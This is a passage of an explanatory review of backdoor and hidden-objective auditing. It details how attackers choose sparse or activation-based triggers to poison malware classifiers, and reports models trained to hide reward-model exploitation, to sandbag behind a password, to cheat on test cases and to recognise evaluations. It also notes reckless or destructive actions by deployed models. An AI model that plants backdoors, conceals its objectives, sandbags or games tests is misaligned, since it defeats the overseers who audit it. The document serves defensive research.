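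To find the empty regions, they divide the range of each feature into five segments and calculate a variation ratio,

VR = 1 − f / N

where N is the number of files and f the number in the fullest segment. If 9,900 of 10,000 files fall in one segment, the ratio is 0.01. If the files spread evenly over all five, it is 0.8. The attacker chooses features with the lowest ratios, takes the emptiest segment that still contains some files, and uses the rarest value there. For the count of registry references in EMBER, this method chose 874. The older rare-value method, which doesn't divide the range into segments, chose 77.

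The attacker also has to choose which harmless programs should carry the trigger. If a program looks obviously harmless, the classifier can label it correctly without learning the trigger. So Tian and colleagues looked for harmless programs that were atypical according to a classifier. They gave each one a p-value, the share of harmless programs at least as unusual, and kept those with p-values below 0.01.

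They then poisoned a neural network's training data with 30 files, 0.01% of the harmless ones. The table shows how much triggered malware the network still recognised with an eight-feature trigger. The middle column gives results for an earlier method of choosing files, which picks the harmless programs closest to the malware the attacker wants to protect.

| Trigger | Harmless files close to the malware | Atypical harmless files |
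|---|---|---|
| Rare values of influential features | 49% | 5.4% |
| Values from sparse regions | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The trigger made more difference than the choice of files. Accuracy on ordinary programs stayed at about 99.3% throughout the Windows experiments, so testing the network on clean files would not have revealed the attack. Severi and colleagues had used 6,000 poisoned files to get a similar effect on a tree model, but the models differ too much for an exact comparison.

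Yes-or-no features give an attacker fewer options, because each has only two values. With ten poisoned Android apps and a four-feature trigger, the network still recognised 53% of triggered malware. The attacker could compensate with a longer trigger, and using 32 features reduced the figure to 0.5%.

The sparse triggers also fit the definition of a backdoor better than some earlier ones, because that definition requires a clean model to classify triggered inputs correctly. When Tian and colleagues added a four-feature Combined trigger to malware, an unpoisoned network recognised only 44% of it, so the trigger disguised malware even without a backdoor. With their own sparse triggers, an unpoisoned network still recognised 100% of the malware. An auditor who finds a pattern that flips a classifier's verdicts should therefore try it on other classifiers trained for the same job. If it fools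 those too, it is weak evidence that somebody tampered with the first one.

All these figures assume the attacker can edit features directly. When the attacker had to use different training data and could change only the features that can be changed in a real program, the sparse trigger was still the strongest against a neural network but was much less effective against boosted trees.

Tian and colleagues tested eight existing defences. Five didn't work, and the others either damaged the classifier's accuracy or worked only on certain datasets. Their own defence, subspace compression, removes the thinly populated regions before training. A simple version would treat every very high registry count as the same value, so that 874 no longer stood out from 600. They report that compression made classifiers much more robust and that some of the failed defences then worked.

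Compression relies on a list of features with known ranges, and a language model's input has no such list. Text is also far sparser than program measurements. A random string of five words has probably never appeared in any training set. By the reasoning behind this attack, almost any odd phrase would make a good trigger, and a developer can't merge the rare phrases into one without making the model useless. This may help explain why a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a much larger body of text, although Souly and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

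### Networks that read raw bytes

Networks that read raw bytes are harder to backdoor in one respect. In *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) attacked MalConv and a similar network, AvastNet. They trained each network on 250,000 malicious and 250,000 harmless programs, then simulated a routine update with about 32,000 more programs of each type and poisoned it.

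The simplest trigger was a random string of bytes added to the end of harmless programs, which kept their correct labels. MalConv barely learned it. At most 8.5% of triggered malware got past the network, compared with 4% of the test malware after a clean update, and this took a 2,000-byte trigger and an update in which 30% of the files were poisoned. AvastNet was more vulnerable, letting through 39.4% with a 2,000-byte trigger and 5% poison, although adding more poison didn't steadily increase the figure. Retraining on a small clean dataset removed these backdoors.

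The labels made a large difference. When the researchers put a 175-byte trigger in malware and labelled that malware harmless, about 90% of malware with the trigger evaded both networks. This attack requires control of the labels, which an employee may have but an outsider who submits files to a threat feed does not.

The researchers suspected that the simple trigger failed because of pooling. MalConv slides learned filters along the program and keeps only each filter's strongest response in the whole file. Random bytes at the end rarely produce the strongest response, so information about them may never reach the later layers.

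They therefore defined the trigger in terms of the learned features themselves. For each filter i, the attacker calculates the average response to malware, Mᵢ, and to harmless programs, Gᵢ. The attacker then picks a few filters at random and sets a target for each:

Tᵢ = max(Mᵢ, Gᵢ) + δ

If a filter averages 0.4 on malware and 0.7 on harmless software, and δ is 0.1, the target is 0.8, which is high enough to survive pooling in a typical program of either kind. To put the trigger into a file, the attacker tries random bytes one at a time in places that don't affect the program and keeps each byte that brings the response closer to the target. Two files can therefore carry the same trigger without sharing any bytes.

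An attacker with full knowledge of the network got all 4,000 pieces of test malware past MalConv by using 13 of these features to poison 32 files, or 0.1% of the update. An attacker who knew only the architecture got just 32% through with 9% poison, and one who also knew a fifth of the original training data got 38% through with 3%.

Raw-byte networks have difficulty learning simple triggers, which protects them against a casual attacker but not against one who has stolen a copy of the network. An analyst searching that attacker's poisoned files for a common string of bytes would find nothing, because the files have in common only the network's response to them. A language-model auditor is in a similar position when the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase, and both have to examine what the model computes.

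### What a working file rules out

An attacker targeting a malware classifier has to keep the file working, which limits the triggers they can use. For the PDF models, TrojAI's organisers used software to check whether a valid document could have each altered set of measurements, and discarded the sets that failed. They restricted Android triggers to the permissions and hardware components that an app declares in its manifest file, because an attacker can easily add such entries. In network traffic, they changed only the payload, the part of a packet that carries the message, so that the headers stayed valid. For Windows programs, they inserted a new section.

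Features also depend on one another. For example, adding an unnamed section to a program also raises its total number of sections and changes its mix of bytes, so an attacker can't set one of these features without changing the others. Tian and colleagues began with the same 35 directly editable EMBER features as Severi and colleagues and ended with 16 that an attacker can control well.

Suppose a trigger uses four of those 16 features and activates whenever each of the four values falls in a particular fifth of its range. There are 1,820 ways to choose four features from 16 and 625 ways to choose a fifth for each of the four, which makes about 1.1 million candidates. An auditor could test all of them on a small classifier, but nobody could test every five-token trigger in text.

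A defender could go further and erase every part of a program that could hold a trigger without the program breaking. D'Onghia and colleagues describe a proof of concept by other researchers that replaces everything except code with zeros, apparently without losing accuracy. They accept that it would defeat their own attacks, but doubt that it would work well in practice. The other researchers tested mostly unpacked programs, whereas real malware often hides its code in compressed or unusual sections, and erasing those would remove evidence the classifier needs.

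Text has no equivalent restriction, since a prompt with a nonsense word in the middle is still a valid prompt. An attacker may want the trigger to look natural so that readers don't notice it, or may choose something that already occurs in the victim's work, as Hu and colleagues did with file paths. These choices narrow the possible triggers, but not to a list that an auditor could work through.

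Agents may be a partial exception. A coding agent receives some of its input in fixed fields, such as the date, operating system, current folder and user permissions. An auditor can vary these one by one, as an analyst can vary the entries in an Android manifest, but the rest of the prompt is free text.

### Making a feature list with a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to give the language-model auditor a list. If h is an activation, f the strengths of the SAE's learned features on it, and ĥ the approximation that the SAE rebuilds from f, training typically minimises

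‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries in f)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ makes the description of each activation shorter and more readable but less accurate.

The feature list leaves out whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, which can include a backdoor's trigger. Suppose activations have only three numbers, and the SAE has learned directions for the first two. If a trigger changes an activation from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 2), the feature list is the same for both: "feature 1 at strength 3". The only sign of the trigger is in the error, h − ĥ. Real SAEs have many more directions than the activation has numbers, but the penalty on f can have a similar effect. Giving a pattern its own direction barely improves the score if the pattern almost never occurs in the SAE's training text, as is the case for a good trigger.

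An auditor can look for inputs where the error is unusually large. A large error would only show that the model did something the list doesn't cover, which could also happen with a rare language or a badly formatted table.

### TrojAI's test on a poisoned language model

Reese and colleagues describe a direct test of whether an SAE finds a backdoor's feature. The test used two small RoBERTa models that answer questions about a passage of text. One was clean, and the other had been trained to give the word "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the passage. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features each on the outputs of all 12 layers.

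The features looked sensible. The researchers collected the words that activated some of them in the clean model, and one feature seemed to respond to quantities, another to expressions of relative time, especially the past, and another to media, especially music.

To look for a backdoor feature, the researchers made three sets of Wikipedia passages. One set contained "playfully", another contained "talkative", a false trigger chosen because it is about as common, and the third was a random sample. Passages containing "playfully" probably differ from others in subject, and this alone would activate different features. To limit this problem, the researchers recorded features only on neutral words of a particular kind, such as years, US cities, sports or school subjects. In a sentence about an experiment in 2024, for example, they kept only the features active on "2024".

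They compared the sets by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (features active in both sets) / (features active in either set)

Suppose that, in the clean model, ordinary passages activate features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and passages with "playfully" activate 1, 2, 3 and 5. They share three features out of five, so the IoU is 0.6. In the poisoned model, ordinary passages still activate 1, 2, 3 and 4, but passages with "playfully" activate 1, 2, 8 and 9. They now share two features out of six, so the IoU is 0.33. The drop of 0.27 would suggest that the poisoned model responds unusually to the trigger.

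In several layers, the overlap was lower in the poisoned model, but it was also lower when the researchers compared harmless sets without the real trigger. Two separately trained models apparently differ in how much their features vary from text to text, whether or not one has a backdoor. The researchers therefore couldn't conclude that the SAEs had learned a feature for the trojan, though they might well have reported one if they hadn't tested a false trigger.

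The test covered only one pair of small models and one trigger, so it doesn't show that SAEs can't find backdoors. The researchers also say that training SAEs without supervision is difficult. The test may have missed the place where the backdoor acts, too. The passages apparently came without questions, so the poisoned model may have had no occasion to give its planted answer. Recording features on words like "2024" would also miss a feature that is active only on "playfully".

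The researchers suggest using more knowledge of the trojan's behaviour when training the SAE, so that it concentrates on that behaviour. This could work in a laboratory, but an auditor who already had that knowledge would need the SAE much less.

### Comparing features with those of a clean model

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer approach that combines SAEs with model diffing, the comparison of two versions of a model. The researchers give the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored counterpart, encode both sets of activations with an SAE already published for that model family, and select the features whose strength changes most. If a feature for refusing requests averaged 4.0 in the clean model and 0.3 in the backdoored one, it would rank near the top.

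Giving both models the same prompts rules out differences in the subject of the text, which were a problem in the TrojAI test. Using one SAE for both makes feature 5 the same direction in each model. If an auditor trained a new SAE for each model, the two lists of features would be hard to match, because SAE features can change from one training run to the next. However, published SAEs were presumably trained on models without the backdoor, so they might have no feature for a direction that the attack created. The method is therefore most likely to work when the backdoor reuses something the model already had, such as its ability to refuse.

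The method also needs both the trigger and a clean version of the same model, and an auditor of a finished model may have neither. It could still help if different backdoors shift some of the same features. Researchers could plant several backdoors, record which features shift, and check those features in a suspect model. The check would depend on the suspect model's backdoor resembling the planted ones.

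An auditor can also test whether an SAE feature does what its label suggests by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it. If a feature labelled "refusal" is well named, subtracting it should make the model refuse less often. This is a better check than reading the words that activate the feature, because it tests the feature's effect on the model's behaviour and doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation of a word list.

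In principle, an auditor without a trigger could use the same technique to search. In 2025, teams in an auditing game used SAEs to look for a hidden objective, also without a trigger. A model like the one in TrojAI's test would have 196,608 features, 16,384 in each of 12 layers. An auditor could amplify each feature on ten ordinary prompts and read or automatically screen the roughly two million answers for anything alarming, which is feasible for a small model. But a clean model will also write angrily when a feature for anger is amplified, so an alarming answer would not show that anybody had planted the behaviour.

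## Searching for a hidden objective that needs no trigger

A backdoored malware classifier makes its planted mistake on a few files and handles the rest normally. A language model with a hidden objective might act on it in a recipe, a code review and a letter of complaint, although none of the prompts contains a trigger. The closest counterpart among classifiers is a network that always gets one category wrong, but it makes only one kind of mistake. A hidden objective can produce dozens of odd answers that look unrelated, and the auditor has to work out what they have in common.

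### Security methods that drop out

Trigger inversion can't help here because there is no trigger to reconstruct. Without one, an auditor also can't calculate an attack success rate or build a probe from the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts. Changing the date, the file path or the apparent user wouldn't change the behaviour. Run-time defences that average a model's answers over small random changes to the input would probably fail too. They may stop a backdoor by garbling its trigger, but an objective that applies to every prompt should survive a change of wording.

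Activation clustering and spectral signatures could help only if somebody planted the objective with a dedicated set of documents. TrojAI's detectors based on weight statistics didn't need a trigger, but they had to be trained on a labelled collection of models. Nobody has such a collection of frontier models with and without hidden objectives.

An auditor can still talk to the model, search its training data for a cause, compare it with an earlier version, or inspect its activations while it does something odd. Researchers have tested these approaches by planting an objective in a model and asking colleagues to find it.

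### Training a model to exploit its graders

The best-known test is in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The planted objective exploits a common way of training chatbots, in which developers train a reward model to imitate people's judgements of answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The researchers made up 52 systematic errors that reward models might make, and called them biases. According to one of them, reward models give high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to do three things:

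1. Believe that reward models really have these 52 biases, by training it on model-written documents that said so.
2. Exploit 47 of the 52 biases.
3. Never admit why it did so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Without the last step, the model's answers readily revealed that its objective was to get a high score, so the audit would have been very short.

The researchers also had to show that they had planted an objective and not just 47 separate habits. The only thing the 52 behaviours share is that the model has learned that reward models like them. A model with only the habits would have no reason to show the other five behaviours, so the researchers left those five out of the second step and tested for them afterwards. They also told the model about new errors at test time. They report that it tended to do whatever it believed reward models would rate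 highly, including things it had not been trained to do.

Imitation might explain some of this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours, found that training a model on documents that describe a behaviour is enough to make the model show it. Haiku had seen documents about all 52 biases, so it might have been copying what they described. The errors introduced only at test time are a better check, because no training document could have mentioned them.

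### Four blind teams

The researchers who trained the model kept its history secret from four teams of auditors. Each team first investigated freely. Anthropic then told each team about one of the model's 52 biases and asked for its cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit errors in reward models and list the 52 biases.

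Three teams could search a representative sample of the training data, while the fourth had no training data. Anthropic also varied the teams' access to the model.

The teams found many oddities by chatting with the model. For example, it put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors wrote the opening words of the model's answer as if it were making private notes on what to leave out, and it sometimes continued that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

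The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. Each successful team found the very small part of the data that discussed reward-model biases. They could then read the list of biases there or ask the model for everything it knew about them.

This matches experience in security, where defenders with the training files had many more options than a customer with only the finished classifier. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of the data from differences in skill or in access to the model, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. The grading also favoured teams with the data, because they could read the model's 52 unrelated habits there, while a team that correctly guessed the cause from conversation alone would still have had to discover them one by one.

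Anthropic points out that auditors can't expect a real model's training data to include a small set of documents that fully explains the problem. A chatbot that learned to exploit a real reward model would have done so by trial and error, and nobody would have written down a list of the flaws it exploited.

### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

The fastest team found the crucial documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The route went roughly like this:

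1. Give the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. List the SAE features that are active on it.
3. For each feature, read the training examples on which it is most active.
4. Notice a feature whose examples discuss biases in reward models.
5. Read those documents and collect the biases.

The third and fifth steps need the training data. Without it, the researcher could have listed the active features but would have had to interpret them from other text, which might have contained nothing about reward-model biases.

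The success at first astonished Anthropic's researchers, because the SAE seemed to have extracted information that the model held but would not reveal. They then tried semantic search, a simpler method that ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence as the query, it found the documents about reward models equally well. Both the sentence and the documents discuss AI systems with unintended behaviours, so a search engine could match them without looking inside the model. Success in this game therefore depended mostly on access to the training data, and the SAE was one of several ways to search it.

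The omelette recipe is a better test of the SAE because the query doesn't reveal the answer. Semantic search with the chocolate omelette recipe as the query finds other recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about cooking and some about reward-model biases. By switching the reward-model features on and off, the researchers found that they caused the model to add chocolate.

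That is a stronger result than TrojAI's failed search for a trojan feature. As with SHAP, the analyst starts from one strange output and traces it back to its cause, but here the cause is an idea inside the model rather than a value in the file. The method still works only if somebody notices that chocolate in an omelette is strange. The model had also been trained on documents about its own motive, which probably made the matching feature easier to recognise. An objective learned through trial and error might not have such a clear feature. Anthropic concludes that its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

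### Making the model speak as the user

After the game, Anthropic's researchers studied the auditing techniques more systematically, including some that no team had used. One technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as the assistant's. The researchers had trained the model not to reveal its motive when it answered as the assistant, but when it wrote both sides, the "user" sometimes asked pointed questions about the model's central behaviour.

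Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner begins in much the same way, by letting a model continue from the point where a user's message would start. Both methods try to elicit what the model learned in training by avoiding the assistant role, in which it was trained to behave well. This is probably the clearest case of a method that works for both backdoors and hidden objectives, since it needs neither a trigger nor a clean reference.

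In a later game, however, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that models trained to hide their abilities did not incriminate themselves this way any more often than harmless models did. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so they may have had no description of their behaviour to repeat.

### Replacing the teams with agents

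A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same Haiku model to AI agents, which can start over as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this let researchers repeat an audit and measure its success.

Bricken and colleagues built three agents. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was that it stuck to an early guess. Running many copies in parallel and having an outer loop combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

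If ten independent attempts each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But a person or program would have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. This is harder in a real audit than in a game, because nobody can grade the reports against a known answer.

The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that the researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. This is easier than an open search, because the agent was told what to look for. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to see what turned up, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to read the large number of possibly worrying transcripts it produced.

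The researchers found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to solving the original game. They had also used that game to develop the investigator, so its 42% result may overstate how well it would do on a new model.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on one model with one objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, a preference for Russia's interests shows up only in policy discussions.

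Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder one used only answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one, known as KTO, also marked confessions as bad examples. With 14 behaviours, these combinations made 56 models. Before the training against confession, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

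The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. In each set-up it could chat with the target and use at most one extra tool. It had no access to training data, so it was in a similar position to the team that failed in 2025. It submitted ten guesses in each audit, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

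| Extra tool | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
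| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each of the three best tools has a helper model write a varied batch of inputs, run them all and return the results, without looking inside the model being audited. When the agent had the same methods but had to write the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. So part of the failure was due to the agent rather than the method.

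Tools that read or change activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but barely changed it on the equivalent models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than without them.

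SAEs gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent identified this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. It saw SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government, and followed up with questions about policy. This is some evidence that SAEs can help without the training data. But two of the batch methods found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 audits, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, found it in 14.

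The agents didn't always make good use of a lead. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. An SAE feature for the format of competitive programming problems came close to the hidden behaviour, but the agents followed it with general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty also misled the agents, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had never been trained to commit.

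Behaviours that show up all the time were the easiest to find. In ordinary conversation, the agent reliably spotted flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. The lack of a trigger therefore helps an auditor see that something is wrong. In the 2025 game, the teams soon had a long list of odd behaviours, and the hard part was finding a single explanation for them. AuditBench measures whether an agent can name a behaviour, which is a smaller task than finding its cause.

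How the researchers trained the model mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded on 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on that group. Anthropic had used documents to teach the Haiku model about reward-model biases, so the 2025 teams may have faced one of the easier kinds of target.

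Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely, so even 22% could be too optimistic for a real hidden objective. But they think more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

### A game about hidden ability

AuditBench did not measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model, because every target had something to find. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations did include harmless models in their game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities so that a safety test underestimates the danger.

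The red team, which built the models, trained two of the five to do badly unless the input contained a password. This reverses a normal backdoor, since the unwanted behaviour is the default and the hidden pattern switches it off. The auditors, called the blue team, could see the poor performance without knowing any password, but they couldn't tell from a low score whether a model was hiding its ability or lacked it. They also had a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which they knew to be harmless.

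In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
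| Oak | Trained it to do badly on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the small reference model, with layers added that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

Taylor and colleagues counted one correct verdict out of five in the first phase and two in the second. At the end of the first phase, the blue team was confident that only Cedar was fit for release, but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. A sandbagger counted as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident, so the team probably exaggerated its suspicions a little, but this can't explain why it ranked Cedar as the safest.

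Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes, and the harmless models' strange habits looked like signs of deceit. The blue team even suspected Yew, which was in effect the same model as the trusted reference. The team expected Yew to be more capable, so it interpreted repeated failures as deliberate.

The probes did better than the people. The blue team trained them on activations from models that were told to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and then given true or false statements. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the double negatives that the red team had taught Baobab and Oak also set off the probes, and the blue team couldn't separate that effect from a real signal. It had no way to confirm what the probes were measuring, so it mostly disregarded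 them and didn't act on their warning about Cedar, which was correct.

The blue team's most useful method was to train the suspect model on one correct solution to a test problem, written by a stronger Claude model. A model that is hiding an ability should improve sharply after this, while a model without the ability can't learn much from one example. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team changed its verdict. Oak would also have gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks, but the team ran out of time to try it. The method also produced false alarms. Harmless Baobab gained ten points on a science test, and the trusted reference model gained ten on a reasoning test.

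This method relies on tests with correct answers. It could reveal that a model is hiding its skill at hacking, but no such test exists for a model that subtly favours one company's products. The researchers also tried SAEs once they knew which models had hidden objectives. They found some suspicious features but couldn't say whether a team without that knowledge would have avoided false alarms.

### Inspecting models before release

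In all these exercises, somebody knew whether the model had a hidden objective. When a developer audits a model before release, nobody knows, so a clean result can mean either that the model has no hidden objective or that the audit missed one.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of hidden objectives, as the best AuditBench tool did, the chance that one remains after a clean result is

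(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

At the 22% success rate of the hardest AuditBench group, the chance falls only to 8%. An audit can therefore look thorough and still barely change the estimate. Nobody knows the success rate for production models, because researchers have measured it only on planted behaviours.

Anthropic has published the most about examining the internals of its models before release. In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers found features that were active when a scenario looked artificial, such as a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when they suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often. In some cases it also showed misaligned behaviour more often, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

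The experiment matters for hidden objectives because recognising a test can itself act as a trigger, as in ARC's analogy. Suppressing the features let the auditors remove one possible trigger without building a perfectly realistic scenario. But they had to think of this trigger first, and the method works only if the suppressed features capture all the model's information about whether it is being tested.

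By 2026, this kind of inspection had become more extensive. Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations at scale across transcripts from reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and the researchers used gradients to identify those that affected the output.

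*Section 4a*, a companion summary of the alignment assessment, reports that when Mythos Preview broke rules, these methods regularly showed activity linked to rule-breaking and concealment, even where the model's written reasoning gave no sign of it. This is evidence against relying on the written reasoning alone. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals but concluded that the remaining risks were not negligible. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar finding for Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Internal analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions at the time.

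These findings come from individual episodes in which an auditor sees a model do something wrong and examines its activations during the act, much as a malware analyst examines a file that got the wrong verdict. The method can show that the model had information that it was breaking a rule, but not that a lasting objective connects one episode to the next. In the Mythos 5 case, the model was serving the user's goal. Feature names are also guesses, so "guilt and shame" may mean little more than that the model is processing a situation people would write about in those terms.

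The conclusion that a model has no hidden objective therefore has to rest on more than inspection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) claims that there are no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment that depends on context. It bases this on the pre-release assessment, experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. This last point concerns how likely a hidden objective is in the first place, which matters a great deal if audits miss many of them.

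An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. It objects that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test, and that most of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique acknowledges that none of this shows Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The objection about shared assumptions doesn't apply to the auditing games, because a human red team knew the answer and could tell when a verdict was wrong.

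In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had become less certain in its risk assessment because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It did not attribute this change to anything found by looking inside the models.

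## Measuring false alarms and finding a clean reference

The auditors in the sandbagging game had a clean reference model and still raised a false alarm about Yew, a harmless copy of it.

Most methods for judging a finished model rely on comparison. TrojAI's weight detectors compare a suspect model with a labelled collection of models, Neural Cleanse compares the classes of one network with each other, and model diffing compares two versions of the same model. An alarm means only that the suspect differs from whatever the auditor compared it with, which could be due to tampering or to different training.

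### Training a classifier on other models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, made the comparison with models they had trained themselves. Their method, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), needs only the ability to send inputs to the suspect model and read its outputs. It has five steps:

1. Collect a small clean dataset for the suspect model's task. In their tests, 2% of the size of the original training set was enough.
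2. Train a group of clean "shadow" models on it, each from different random starting weights.
3. Train a second group on poisoned copies of the data, drawing each model's attack settings at random from a broad range.
4. Run the same ten inputs through every shadow model, and train a classifier to tell from the outputs which models have backdoors.
5. Run the ten inputs through the suspect and give its outputs to the classifier.

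The optimiser starts with ten random inputs and adjusts them together with the classifier until they bring out the differences between the two groups. For a malware classifier, the inputs could become feature vectors that match no real program. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect, because the auditor uses them only to learn how a backdoor tends to change a model's answers.

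The method's average AUC was 0.97 across image, speech, text and tabular tasks, and it also detected kinds of attack that Xu and colleagues had left out of the third step. They tried training the classifier only on clean models, so that anything unusual counted as backdoored, but this worked only some of the time. A version that picks part of the detector at random on each run still had an AUC of about 0.90 against attackers who knew the system. But Yang and colleagues later evaded MNTD with a backdoor that protects a single malware family.

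MNTD is an old method, and it is hard to apply to a modern language model because an auditor has to train many shadow models for the suspect model's task. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, so training each shadow model on 2% as much data would take 5.2 billion tokens. Ten inputs are also very few for testing a system that can write about anything.

### What a reference adds to weight analysis

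Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without using inputs. The TrojAI team that fitted a logistic regression to models' weights also tested how much a clean reference helps, by running the detector with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights from each suspect model's. Reese and colleagues report the AUCs.

| Task | Labelled models for training | With reference | Without |
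|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, earlier round | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Object detection, later round | 121 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Simulated agents, earlier round | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulated agents, later round | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtracting the reference helped in three rounds and made little or no difference in the others. In the later object-detection round, the detector still did about as well as chance after the subtraction, while the best competing method reached 0.93. Even with a reference, the team needed more than a hundred labelled models in each round.

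When an auditor has few labelled models, some weights will separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by chance. If there are ten of each, and a weight varies at random with no connection to the backdoor, the chance that its ten highest values all fall in the same group is 2 in 184,756, or about 1 in 92,000. In a model with a million weights, about eleven would separate the two groups perfectly by luck. In a model with 7 billion, about 76,000 would. A classifier that relied on these weights would score perfectly on the twenty models but do no better than chance on new models.

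Detection is easier on small networks. On networks that classify pictures of clothing, the same team reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 labelled models. In a separate test with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, a detector based on weight statistics became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this trend, partly because a larger model gives the detector more measurements and so requires more labelled examples. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

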